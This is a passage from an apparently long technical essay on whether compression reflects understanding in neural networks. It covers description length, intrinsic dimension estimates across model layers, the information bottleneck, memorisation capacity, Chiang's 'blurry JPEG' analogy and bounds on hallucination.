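Minimising description length did best in every case, but it did not always keep the correct rule. For the brackets, the network it chose took 252 fewer bits to describe than the hand-built one and only 9 more bits to encode the training data. Its total was therefore 243 bits shorter, even though its predictions on the test strings were slightly wrong.

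Abudy and colleagues also helped the search by letting it use the special operations that the hand-built networks relied on, such as taking the remainder after division by 3.

They also tried ordinary gradient descent, starting from a correct network for strings with equal runs of a's, b's and c's. With no penalty, the network's measured length rose from 599 bits to about 20,000, but its test loss hardly changed. Tiny adjustments had turned simple fractions into complicated ones. DeMoss and colleagues remove this kind of meaningless detail before they measure.

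These experiments are better evidence than the grokking curves are that pressure for a short description can lead to a general rule. But the networks were tiny, and the parity experiment in the previous section suggests that larger networks trained by gradient descent may not find the short solution even when the objective favours it.

### A compact circuit as principled understanding

Beckmann and Queloz treat the modular addition network as an example of the highest of three kinds of understanding. Another of the three, conceptual understanding, means having an internal feature that connects different appearances of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet, for instance, had a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to pictures of it and to descriptions in several languages. When researchers amplified the feature, the model described itself as the bridge.

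State-of-the-world understanding connects such features into facts, like the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball. It can also track a changing situation, as the Othello model does with its board. Principled understanding unifies many facts under one principle. It requires a compact circuit, which is a part of the network that carries out a procedure from which those facts follow. On this view, a network that replaces memorised sums with rotation has moved from state-of-the-world understanding to principled understanding.

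Beckmann and Queloz argue that the addition circuit meets the main conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding, including Hills's. The circuit clearly unifies the sums, but whether it meets Hills's conditions is less clear, since they include explaining the answer and reasoning about similar cases with different facts. The network can't explain anything, and it has no input for any number above 112. Anyone can adapt the one-line program to modulo 97 by replacing 113 with 97, whereas the network would need new weights. Two compact forms of the same rule can therefore differ greatly in what else they can be used for.

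They also count it in the circuit's favour that weight decay pushes the network towards simpler solutions. But the experimenters chose to use weight decay, and the finished network has no preference for simplicity that it could apply to a new problem.

Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge part of this limitation by calling the network's understanding crystallised, meaning fixed during training. Fluid understanding is the ability to find a new principle while solving an unfamiliar problem. They say this is usually hard for language models, citing Chollet's ARC puzzles, but newer models have largely solved the first version of that test, so the claim no longer holds for it.

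### Rules and shortcuts in full-size models

Beckmann and Queloz describe procedures, memorised facts and heuristics in large language models. These often work in parallel on a single task. Claude 3.5, for example, added 36 and 59 by combining one mechanism that estimated the sum at roughly 92 with others that worked out its final digits, giving 95.

Other parts of a network can also override a circuit that follows a correct rule. Researchers have found a circuit in language models that follows the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms respond to whether the argument's statements are plausible. The models therefore tend to reject valid arguments with absurd premises.

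A single total can't distinguish these mechanisms. In a model of 30 billion bits, a new 300-bit rule changes the total by one part in a hundred million. If the model then discarded 26,000 bits of memorised sums, the total would fall by less than one part in a million. A larger fall might only mean that the model had forgotten some facts.

In 2025, Jack Merullo and colleagues separated weights that matter for many inputs from weights that matter for only a few. Removing the second group made models much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely preserved their logical reasoning. We could learn more about a model's rules by measuring the description length of each group separately than by using one figure for the whole network.

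Researchers have found compact circuits in full-size models for several specific tasks. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line by rotating its representation of the number of characters so far in the line, much as the small network rotates numbers to add them. These findings show that large models learn some general procedures, but not what share of their behaviour depends on them, or whether a model's description became shorter when a circuit formed. In the Pythia language models, the measured description length rose over much of training.

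## The dimension of language model representations, layer by layer

The weights of the Pythia language models became harder to compress over much of training. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) found a similar change in the internal states of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. The estimated intrinsic dimension of these states rose in every layer as the model learned, whereas someone who equates understanding with compression might have expected it to fall.

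A language model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and each layer in turn adds changes to it. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) notes that a transformer's vectors have the same number of entries after every layer, which makes its layers easier to compare than those of many image networks. The five models Cheng and colleagues tested have 32 layers and vectors with 4,096 entries. To represent a whole text, researchers usually take the vector of its last token, because only that token can draw on the whole text. At each layer, 10,000 texts therefore give 10,000 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

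These points may still lie on a surface of only a few dimensions. Suppose a camera takes 10,000-pixel photographs of a clock with only one hand. Each photograph is a point with 10,000 coordinates, but the angle of the hand determines all of them, so the photographs lie along a closed curve. Adding another hand that moved independently would turn the curve into a two-dimensional surface, and changes in the room's lighting would add a third dimension.

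The dimension of a surface is also roughly the number of extra bits needed to halve the error in locating a point on it. Similarly, halving the permitted loss adds λ bits to the description of a network's weights.

### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

Nobody can directly inspect a surface in 4,096 dimensions, so researchers estimate its dimension from the distances between points. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, which needs only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour (r₁) and its second nearest (r₂).

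In d dimensions, the volume of a ball of radius r is proportional to r^d. Draw a ball around a point that reaches exactly as far as its second neighbour. The nearest neighbour lies somewhere inside. If the points are scattered evenly in this small region, the chance that the nearest neighbour lies within a smaller radius r is the smaller ball's share of the volume, (r/r₂)^d. Now let μ = r₂/r₁. This ratio is greater than some number m when the nearest neighbour lies within r₂/m, so

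P(μ > m) = m^(−d).

In two dimensions, a quarter of all points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as their nearest. In 20 dimensions, only about one point in a million does, because almost all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface.

It follows that the natural logarithm of μ has an average of 1/d. With N points, the estimate is therefore

d = N / Σ ln μ,

which is also the value of d that makes the observed ratios most probable. For example, if 10,000 texts give a sum of 500, the mean of ln μ is 0.05 and the estimated dimension is 20. If the mean were 0.1, the estimate would be 10.

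The density of the points cancels out, because doubling every distance leaves the ratios unchanged. The method also handles curvature, because it uses only each point's immediate surroundings. Facco and colleagues applied it to 2,500 points from a sheet rolled up in three dimensions and estimated a dimension of 2.01.

Facco and colleagues calculate d by fitting a straight line to the ratios, so they can drop the largest 10%, which helps when the data contain outliers. In one test where the true dimension was 20, a few extreme points lowered the estimate to 6.05, and dropping the largest ratios raised it to 22.16.

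### Scale, noise and sample size

The assumption of random scatter can fail badly. If a network placed the numbers from 0 to 112 at equal distances around a circle, each number would have two nearest neighbours at the same distance. Every μ would then be 1 and its logarithm 0, so the estimated dimension would be infinite instead of one.

A more common problem is that noise raises the estimate when neighbouring points are close together. A sheet of paper, similarly, looks two-dimensional from across a room and three-dimensional under a microscope. Facco and colleagues reproduced this effect with 50,000 points on a flat plane, adding tiny random shifts in 20 other directions. Samples of about 1,000 points gave an estimate of 2. In larger samples the neighbours were closer together, so the shifts made up more of the distance between them, and the estimate rose. Very small samples gave estimates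 closer to 1.

The usual remedy is to look for a range of scales over which the estimate stays about the same. A later method, GRIDE, compares a point's distances to farther neighbours, such as the 16th and the 32nd. Cheng and colleagues used GRIDE and chose the scale by eye.

High dimensions are even harder to estimate. If 10,000 points are scattered in a 20-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, each point has on average a ten-thousandth of the volume, the same as a cube with sides of 0.63. A point's immediate surroundings therefore extend most of the way across the cube, and halving the spacing would take about a million times as many points. In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) accordingly treat estimates above about 20 as lower bounds. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte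 and Rügamer (2026) found that the underestimate grows drastically as the true dimension increases.

### Curved surfaces and principal components

An older approach, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the perpendicular directions in which the points vary most. The linear dimension is the number of directions needed to account for most of the variance, often 90%. PCA overcounts when the points lie on a curved shape, such as a circle, which is one-dimensional but has a linear dimension of two.

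The network that adds modulo 113 is a more extreme case. It represents each number by positions on five dials, with two coordinates per dial. Since one number determines all five positions, the representations lie along a single curve, but if the dials are equally large, PCA needs nine directions to reach 90% of the variance.

Ansuini and colleagues found a similar gap in VGG-16, a network that classifies photographs. In its last hidden layer, PCA gave a dimension of about 200 and TwoNN about 18. The PCA estimate also changed from layer to layer in much the same way in trained and untrained networks, while the TwoNN estimate followed a different pattern in each.

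Cheng and colleagues tried 12 dimension estimators on language models in 2023, three of which gave no sensible results. Methods based on neighbours were the best at predicting how many bits a model needed for a text, and PCA was among the worst. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* cites a study by Lee and colleagues that suggests the same.

According to the 2026 paper's summary, nonlinear dimension reflected how word meanings combine, while linear dimension reflected more superficial properties of the text.

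### Image and protein networks

The first systematic results came from image networks, and they seemed to support the idea that learning is compression. Ansuini and colleagues examined 14 networks that classify photographs. For photographs of a single category, the estimated dimension in most networks rose to between 100 and 120 in the early layers and then fell steadily. In the last hidden layer, for photographs of all categories, it ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to about 25 in AlexNet. The dimension in that layer had a correlation of 0.94 with the error rate on new photographs.

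Two controls strengthened the result. In an untrained network, the dimension hardly changed from layer to layer. In a small network that had memorised random labels for handwritten digits, it rose in the later layers instead of falling.

Ansuini and colleagues traced the early rise in dimension to irrelevant variation in the input. They changed the brightness of each digit image by a random amount, which stretched the data along one direction and reduced its estimated dimension from about 13 to about 3. When they trained a network on these images, the estimated dimension rose in the early layers, presumably because the network was filtering out the brightness. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes the extreme case, in which multiplying one coordinate by a large factor makes any surface look one-dimensional.

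These networks only had to name a photograph's category, so a good network could discard almost everything else about the photograph. A language model can discard less, because the next word may depend on any detail of the text.

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, studied transformers that learn by predicting parts of their own input. In models of protein sequences, the dimension of the representations peaked at 20 to 32 in the first third of the layers, then dropped to between 5 and 7. These low-dimensional layers grouped related proteins best. With close relatives excluded, about 80% of a protein's nearest neighbours there were its distant relatives, compared with 40% in the last hidden layer.

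Image models also had an early peak in dimension. In the largest one, the dimension rose to 32 and then fell to 22. The layers near this minimum were best at placing images of the same category close together. A preliminary test on Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, found three peaks, and sentences with similar sentiment were closest together at the first minimum. These results suggest that networks first expand their data and then compress it into a meaningful form.

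### Dimension and code length

In 2023, Cheng and colleagues compared dimension directly with predictive compression. They ran three OPT language models, with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, on a range of data sets. For each data set, they compared the highest dimension in any layer with the model's perplexity, which rises with log loss. The rank correlation was 0.66 for the smallest model and about 0.5 for the other two, so text that took more bits to encode tended to occupy more dimensions.

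The dimension was nearly always below 100, and it barely grew when the vectors became four times as long. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the dimension peaked between about 19 and 22 in each of six small models, or 1% to 3% of the length of their vectors.

Dimension correlates only moderately with code length, and the two measures depend on different things. For instance, data sets with larger vocabularies had higher dimensions but not higher perplexity.

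### The peak in the middle layers

Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured the dimension of representations at each layer of OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral, using models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks from books, Wikipedia and a mixed collection of text. In every model except OPT, the dimension rose to a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23.

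They then trained probes on each layer's vectors. As the dimension rose, the probes became worse at recovering a sentence's length or the particular words in it, but better at detecting swapped words, out-of-place words and clauses in the wrong order. Their accuracy at detecting these changes was at or near its best within the peak. The same layers were the first to work well for recognising toxic comments and the sentiment of film reviews.

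The peak was absent in untrained models and mostly disappeared for shuffled text. It also began earlier in models that predicted text better (rank correlation 0.65 between its starting layer and the average loss). That correlation comes from 15 measurements of five models, so it is weaker evidence than the shuffling experiment.

| Study | Networks | Highest dimension | Where dimension went with meaning or accuracy |
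|---|---|---|---|
| Ansuini and colleagues | Image classifiers | 100 to 120 in most | Low dimension in the last hidden layer |
| Valeriani and colleagues | Protein transformers | 20 to 32 | Low layers after the peak |
| Valeriani and colleagues | Image transformers | 25 to 32 | Lowest point after the peak |
| Cheng and colleagues | Language models | Tens | Within the peak |

Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement. Valeriani and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens and checked whether similar items were neighbours, while Cheng and colleagues used the last token and trained probes. A probe can find information that has little effect on which points are close together. The probes also stayed accurate in the layers after the peak, where the dimension was lower. The models may therefore compute the structure of a sentence in many dimensions and then keep the result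 in fewer.

The shuffling result conflicts with the 2023 study, in which shuffled text had a higher dimension than ordinary text. The earlier study shuffled words within each sequence and used a different estimator. The later one shuffled whole collections before cutting them into sequences. We can't tell which difference reversed the result without an experiment that changes one at a time.

In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found the middle-layer peak again in six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They also compared pairs of sentences that differ in one respect. For example, "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting" is easier for people to process than "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting". The harder version had a higher dimension up to the peak,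 but afterwards the difference vanished or, in four models, reversed. Replacing "and" with "that", so that each clause sat inside the previous one, raised the dimension from around the peak onwards. Ambiguous sentences had slightly higher dimensions than unambiguous ones.

The overall level depended largely on the length of the text, so a difference between two data sets may reflect only a difference in sentence length. The paired comparisons avoid this problem.

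*What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) used language models' vectors for picture captions to predict human brain responses. The predictions were best in layers after the high-dimensional phase, which fits the idea that models use the peak to prepare something that later layers rely on.

### Whether the dimension really rises

Schulte and Rügamer proved that in nearly all networks, the true dimension of the representations cannot rise from one layer to the next, because each layer can stretch distances only up to some fixed factor. Such a function can lower the dimension, as when it flattens a sheet into a line, but can't raise it. For language models, the true dimension is zero, because a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many texts of a given length, and a finite set of points has dimension zero.

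The theorem concerns dimension at infinitely small scales, but the estimators work at the distance between neighbouring points. For example, a thousand points scattered on a ribbon a metre long and a tenth of a millimetre wide are about a millimetre apart along its length, so they look as if they lie on a line. If a layer widens the ribbon to a metre, the estimate rises from 1 to 2, even though the ribbon was always two-dimensional. The brightness experiment showed the same effect in reverse.

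The middle-layer peak can therefore reflect a real change in how the points are arranged, even if the true dimension does not rise. Schulte and Rügamer looked for the cause of the peak in Llama 3.1, Mistral and Pythia, and found that the points move apart in the early layers, with near and far neighbours moving away by similar amounts. If a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances of 10 and 11, and that ratio is typical, the estimated dimension is about 10.5. If both distances grow by 10, to 20 and 21, the estimate rises to about 20.5.

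They also found that the estimates rise and fall together with a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over perpendicular directions. They suggest that a peak indicates that the model's states vary in many directions at once. The close match does not establish that the spread of variance causes the peak. It is also somewhat at odds with the studies in which PCA missed patterns that neighbour-based methods found.

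The estimated dimension can also change while the network's behaviour stays the same. In a simple network, multiplying one neuron's output by 1,000 and dividing the weights that receive it by 1,000 leaves the final output unchanged. But the layer's points then stretch along one direction, and their estimated dimension falls towards 1. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* argues that a linear count of components must stay the same under such changes before we can treat it as a property of the model.

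### Why low dimension is a poor measure of understanding

A lower dimension does not mean better understanding. In the 2024 study, the representations had a lower dimension for shuffled text than for ordinary text, and a lower dimension in untrained language models than in trained ones. A network that turned every text into the same vector would understand nothing, but its representations would have a dimension of zero.

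High dimension is not a good measure of understanding either. The network that memorised random labels had a high dimension in its last layers, and the representations of sentences that people find hard to process had higher dimensions than those of easy ones. The estimated dimension seems to reflect how many independent distinctions a layer makes at a given scale, and some of these distinctions may be useless.

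A compressionist can accept all this, because the dimension of a model's states and the length of its rules are different quantities. The rules of chess are short, but a model that applies them has to represent a position that can vary in dozens of ways. A model that had learned only that White and Black take turns would need only one dimension. Similarly, a model that learns a grammar may need more dimensions to represent each sentence, even though the grammar is much shorter than a list of sentences. This reply preserves the link between understanding and short rules, but it also means that we can't use dimension to test that link.

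The evidence is also mostly correlational. Baroni and colleagues report that removing layers gave results in line with their other findings, but a stronger test would limit the dimension of particular layers and measure which abilities the model loses.

### The dimension of a learning task

Researchers also use "intrinsic dimension" for the number of random directions along which a network's weights must be free to change for it to learn a task. Chunyuan Li and colleagues introduced this measure in 2018. With d directions, the trained weights are

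θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where θ₀ is the list of starting weights, P is a fixed table of random directions and z is a list of d numbers that training adjusts.

In 2020 Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues used this quantity to explain why fine-tuning works so well for language models. A model with billions of weights may need to change them in comparatively few directions to learn a new task. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, relies on a similar idea. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has 16.8 million entries, but LoRA can change it by adding the product of two thin tables. If these are 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, training adjusts only 65,536 numbers.

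A task's dimension is closer to a description length than the dimension of a layer's states is, because the d numbers in z are enough to describe the change to the network. But a small change, like a low excess description length, may only mean that the original model already had most of the ability.

The two quantities may be related. In the 2023 study, data sets with a lower dimension in OPT's internal states were easier to fine-tune on. For the largest model, the rank correlation between dimension and average perplexity during fine-tuning was 0.72. Cheng and colleagues suggest that each kind of dimension limits the other, but they did not test this.

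### The information bottleneck

Another way to measure compression inside a network is to count the bits that a layer keeps about its input. The mutual information I(A;B) is the average number of bits that knowing A saves in describing B. In 2000 Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed choosing a representation Z of an input X that makes

I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y)

as small as possible, where Y is what we want to predict and β sets how much its prediction matters. They called this the information bottleneck.

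Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, and let β be 2. Keeping the exact photograph takes 10 bits and gives 1 bit about the animal, for a score of 10 − 2 × 1 = 8. Keeping only "cat" or "dog" takes 1 bit and gives the same information about the animal, for a score of 1 − 2 × 1 = −1. Keeping nothing scores 0. The best representation, with the lowest score, keeps only the animal.

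In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that networks learn in two phases. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) describes their account as follows. A network first fits its data, and its layers gain information about the right answer. The layers then lose information about the input, and this compression supposedly helps the network generalise.

Andrew Saxe and colleagues disputed this the following year. In a network without noise, distinct inputs usually produce at least slightly different values in a layer, so the layer loses little or no information about them. Researchers round the values into bins to get a measurement that changes. Saxe and colleagues argued that the compression phase came from this rounding, together with activation functions that level off.

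A single neuron shows how this can happen. Suppose its inputs are 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and it applies the function tanh, which levels off at 1. With a weight of 1, the outputs are 0.29, 0.46, 0.60 and 0.72, which fall into four different bins of width 0.1, so the measured information is 2 bits. If training raises the weight to 10, all four outputs exceed 0.99 and fall into the same bin, so the measured information drops to zero. With ReLU, a common function that leaves positive numbers unchanged, the outputs at a weight of 10 would be 3, 5, 7 and 9, which are still in four different bins.

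Saxe and colleagues found no compression phase in ReLU networks. According to *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), they also showed that deep linear networks can generalise without compression. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which defends the two-phase account, cites several later experiments that found compression, some in ReLU networks. *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that a review by Bernhard Geiger argued against a general compression phase, and that another study found compression consistently only in the output layer.

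Networks can therefore generalise without this kind of compression, although the two may occur together in some networks. When the measured information falls, the drop mostly reflects points moving closer together, so it depends on bin size, much as estimates of dimension depend on scale.

### Concepts in models and in people

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) adapted the information bottleneck to compare language models' concepts with people's. It used 1,049 items from classic psychology experiments, in which people had sorted things such as robins and chairs into 34 categories and rated how typical each item was of its category. The researchers grouped the same items by their vectors in more than 40 models.

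The models' groups matched the human categories much better than chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged about 0.55, using each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, which is at least as high as the scores of models a hundred times its size.

The models did much worse on typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so if the vectors matched human judgments, "robin" would be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For most models, the rank correlation between closeness and human ratings was below 0.2. The layers that separated categories best were worse at typicality than the vectors at the input. This is evidence that the vectors represent this distinction only weakly, but a model may still draw it elsewhere, and might answer correctly if asked directly whether robins are more typical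 than penguins.

Shani and colleagues also scored each way of grouping the items X into categories C by

I(X;C) + β × distortion,

where distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group. Lower scores mean better compression for the amount of detail lost. The models' groups scored lower than the human categories in every comparison. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress concepts aggressively, while people keep less efficient categories that preserve more meaning.

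The comparison favours the models, because it measures distortion with the models' own vectors. K-means, which formed the models' groups, also works by reducing that distortion. For example, a model might place five animals along a line, with a robin at 0, a sparrow at 1, a penguin at 6, a trout at 7 and a salmon at 8. People group the penguin with the robin and sparrow, which gives a distortion of 4.2. K-means groups it with the fish, which gives 0.5. Both groupings have one set of three and one of two, so I(X;C) is the same for each. K-means scores better only because people do not sort animals by their positions on this line.

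The score therefore can't show that people are inefficient by their own standards, which might include what an animal eats or whether it lays eggs. It also does not track ability, since Shani and colleagues found no correlation between the models' scores and their results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

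## Language models as lossy compression, and hallucination

Lossy compression always leaves something out, as putting a robin and a sparrow in one group leaves out whatever distinguishes them. In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023) used this idea to explain why chatbots sound knowledgeable and why they make things up.

His essay begins with an incident from 2013, when workers at a German construction company photocopied the floor plan of a house. The rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled all three as 14.13. To save space, the Xerox machine stored a single image for regions it classed as similar, including the three area labels. People would have known not to trust blurred numbers, but the incorrect ones were sharp and readable.

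Chiang then imagines someone who is about to lose access to the internet and has a server with room for only 1% of its text. A lossy program could keep the statistical regularities and drop the wording. It could then answer questions with the gist but not with exact quotations, which is roughly what Chiang thinks ChatGPT does. On this view hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce, are compression artefacts like the wrong areas on the floor plan. Paraphrasing also makes a model look cleverer than it is, because we assume that a student who puts an idea in her own words has understood it.

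### The calculator that GPT-3 did not find

Chiang accepts part of the case for compression. He says the best way to compress a file of a million arithmetic problems would probably be to work out the rules of arithmetic and write a calculator program. If each problem is a sum of two five-digit numbers, storing the answers takes about 17 bits each, or 17 million bits in total, while an addition program takes a few hundred bits. But he objects that GPT-3, the model behind ChatGPT, had not found the rules. It added and subtracted two-digit numbers almost perfectly but got only 10% of five-digit problems right, and its mistakes suggested that it did not carry the 1.

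A program that added each column but never carried would get about 9% of five-digit sums right, which is close to GPT-3's score. The digits in each of the four rightmost columns would have to add up to 9 or less, and each column has a 55% chance of that. But the same program would get only 55% of two-digit sums right, well below GPT-3's score, so GPT-3 must have had some other way of handling small numbers. It seems to have used a mix of methods that each worked only for some sums, which supports Chiang's description of its arithmetic as a superficial approximation.

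Models have since improved so much that we can no longer cite their wrong answers as evidence that they lack the rules. The latest model on OpenAI's loss chart solves open problems in mathematics, and a proof that nobody had written before can't be a blurred copy of a web page. Current models can also write the calculator program Chiang had in mind. However, correct answers don't prove that a model stores arithmetic as one short rule, since Claude 3.5 added numbers by combining a rough estimate with separate mechanisms for the final digits.

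Chiang also said his analogy would stop applying once models produced text good enough to train new models. Because repeatedly saving a JPEG makes it worse, he predicted that OpenAI would try to keep ChatGPT's output out of GPT-4's training data. Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts now meets his condition in mathematics and programming, because checking the attempts adds information they lacked. Resaving a JPEG involves no such check against the original. The analogy still works well for biographical details, which are harder to check automatically.

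### Frozen concentrate

*Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a blog post from a week after the essay, objects that a JPEG tries to recreate one particular picture, while ChatGPT does not need to recreate any particular article. There are many good ways to write a Wikipedia article, and the existing one is in effect a random choice among them. Training removes this randomness, much as a factory removes water from orange juice, and the model adds new randomness when it writes.

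The post connects this idea with the sets used to define sophistication. A program p describes a set S of possible articles, and the real article x is a typical member:

|p| + log₂|S| ≈ K(x).

If x takes 20,000 bits and 15,000 of them record arbitrary choices, then p takes the other 5,000 bits and describes 2^15,000 equally good articles. The 15,000 bits pick out x from among them. No program can find the best p in general, and a practical p also has to run quickly, so real models are likely to make mistakes, according to the post.

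In the comments, a reader defended Chiang by arguing that the original picture in his analogy is the knowledge and grammar in the training text, not its exact words. The two metaphors suit different details. In a sentence about someone's birthday, the exact phrasing is dispensable, but the date matters. Log loss treats both alike, so if the choice of phrasing takes ten bits and the choice among 365 dates takes 8.5, a model reduces its loss slightly more by predicting the phrasing.

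The same language model can also compress text losslessly when an arithmetic coder stores the information the model failed to predict. Loss occurs when the model has to regenerate the text without the coder's output.

### The fewest bits for a tolerable error

Rate–distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, makes the idea of loss exact. It starts with a measure d(x, x̂) of how bad it is to get back x̂ instead of x. The fewest bits per item that keep the average error at or below D are

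R(D) = min I(X; X̂), subject to average d(X, X̂) ≤ D,

where the minimum is over all ways of replacing X with X̂.

Suppose we have to store a long series of fair coin tosses using half a bit per toss. We could keep every other toss and leave the rest blank, or we could guess the rest. But we can do better by letting each stored bit describe several tosses. For example, we could take three tosses at a time and store only which side came up more often. Writing that side three times gets 75% of the tosses right, at a third of a bit per toss. Storing one toss in three and guessing the others also takes a third of a bit but gets only 67% right. Codes for longer blocks do better still. If every error counts equally, the limit is

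R(D) = 1 − h(D), where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D).

| Method at half a bit per toss | Right | Wrong | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep half and leave the rest blank | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Keep half and guess the rest | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Best code without blanks | 89% | 11% | 0% |

The best code without blanks gets far more tosses right than the others, but the stored bits don't show which ones are wrong. It is the best choice if a blank is as bad as an error. If an error is more than about four and a half times as bad as a blank, it is better to leave half the tosses blank. For the same amount of storage, the error measure therefore determines whether the best method leaves blanks or produces unmarked errors.

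The copier behaved as if only the number of wrong dots mattered. An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch has about 8.7 million dots. If each wrong digit changed 300 of them, the six wrong digits on the floor plan changed only 0.02% of the page. By that measure the copy was nearly perfect, but an architect would have accepted slightly crooked walls to get the areas right.

### How much a model can store

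Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how many bits a transformer can hold. They trained small models on random sequences of 64 tokens. Each token was one of 2,048 equally likely values, so encoding a sequence without compression took 704 bits. They calculated how many bits the trained model's predictions saved. Because random sequences contain no patterns to learn, the model could save bits only by storing information about the sequences themselves.

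The total saving rose with the number of sequences, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters could store about 25 million bits, or 36,000 sequences. Doubling parameter precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, which Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li obtained using made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter from the same kind of test that Morris and colleagues ran, but on another family of transformers. These estimates measure how much the models stored in training, so a better training method might store more.

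Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store 28.8 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes), or about 0.002 bits per training token. At four characters per token, the training text would fill about 60 terabytes, roughly 17,000 times the model's capacity. That ratio exaggerates the loss because text is highly compressible, but even if a good predictor needs only 3 bits per token, the text still takes 45 trillion bits, about 1,600 times what the model can store.

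This calculation applies a figure from models with at most 20 million parameters to one 400 times larger. Even if the figure were ten times too low, the model could hold only a small fraction of its training text. Chiang's imaginary server, with room for 1% of the web, could hold a larger share of its text than the model could.

When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary web text, they separated memorisation from generalisation by comparing each model with a reference model trained on much more data. They counted unintended memorisation only where a model compressed the text further than the reference model did. Memorisation grew until the data exceeded the model's capacity, and the model began to get better at predicting new text only after that point. This may be because a model without room for every example has to use what the examples have in common. But a lack of room can't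 be the only reason networks find rules, because the network that learned addition modulo 113 had far more room than it needed to store its training answers.

### Whole books from a lossy model

At an average of 0.002 bits per token, some texts can still lose a larger share of their detail than others. At 500,000 bits per novel, the model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 57,600 novels if it stored nothing else.

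In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, a model with public weights, had memorised the first Harry Potter novel almost completely but had not memorised most of the books they tested. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that commercial models also produced long, nearly word-for-word passages from books. The longest passage from the first Harry Potter novel was 11 times as long for one model as for another. Chiang's claim that exact matches would never turn up was wrong for some famous books.

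Log loss can explain this unevenness. Storing a novel that appears once in the training data saves at most about as many bits as the stored copy uses. If the novel and quotations from it add up to 1,000 copies, storing it in 500,000 bits can save 500 million. This fits the results of Morris and colleagues, who removed duplicates from their web text. With enough data, their models completed passages from the training set hardly more often than passages they had never seen, so the successful completions came from good prediction rather than storage.

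General rules, like popular novels, are worth storing because a model can use them many times. The rules of arithmetic, for example, apply to every sum it processes. Details that are both rare and unpredictable are the most likely to be lost.

### Facts that appear once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

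They explain such errors by connecting writing statements with judging them. Any language model can act as a judge of whether a statement is valid, by accepting the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. Suppose half the statements to be judged are valid and half are random errors. The rate at which the model produces errors when it writes is then at least

2 × (rate of wrong judgements) − |V|/|E| − δ,

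where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of possible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, the statements to which it gives a 70% probability are true about 70% of the time, although δ captures only a weak form of this. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small, since each person has 364 wrong dates.

No judge can do well on birthdays it has never seen, because birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues estimate how common these unseen birthdays are with a method from Alan Turing. The chance that the next item will be new is roughly the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. If 20% of a billion training examples are birthdays that appear once, a perfectly calibrated model will err at least 19% of the time. Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a simpler version of this bound, without prompts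 or "I don't know" answers, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

*Innovation* (2026) obtains a similar bound from the share of a model's statements that are absent from its training data. Suppose only one in 1,000 plausible new statements is true, and nothing in the data helps identify the true ones. Then, with 95% probability, at least 98% of the model's new statements are false.

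Kalai and colleagues' argument does not depend on limited memory. The bound would hold even for a model that stored every training example exactly, because the missing birthdays were never in the data. Chiang's copier, by contrast, scanned all three correct areas and then lost two of them.

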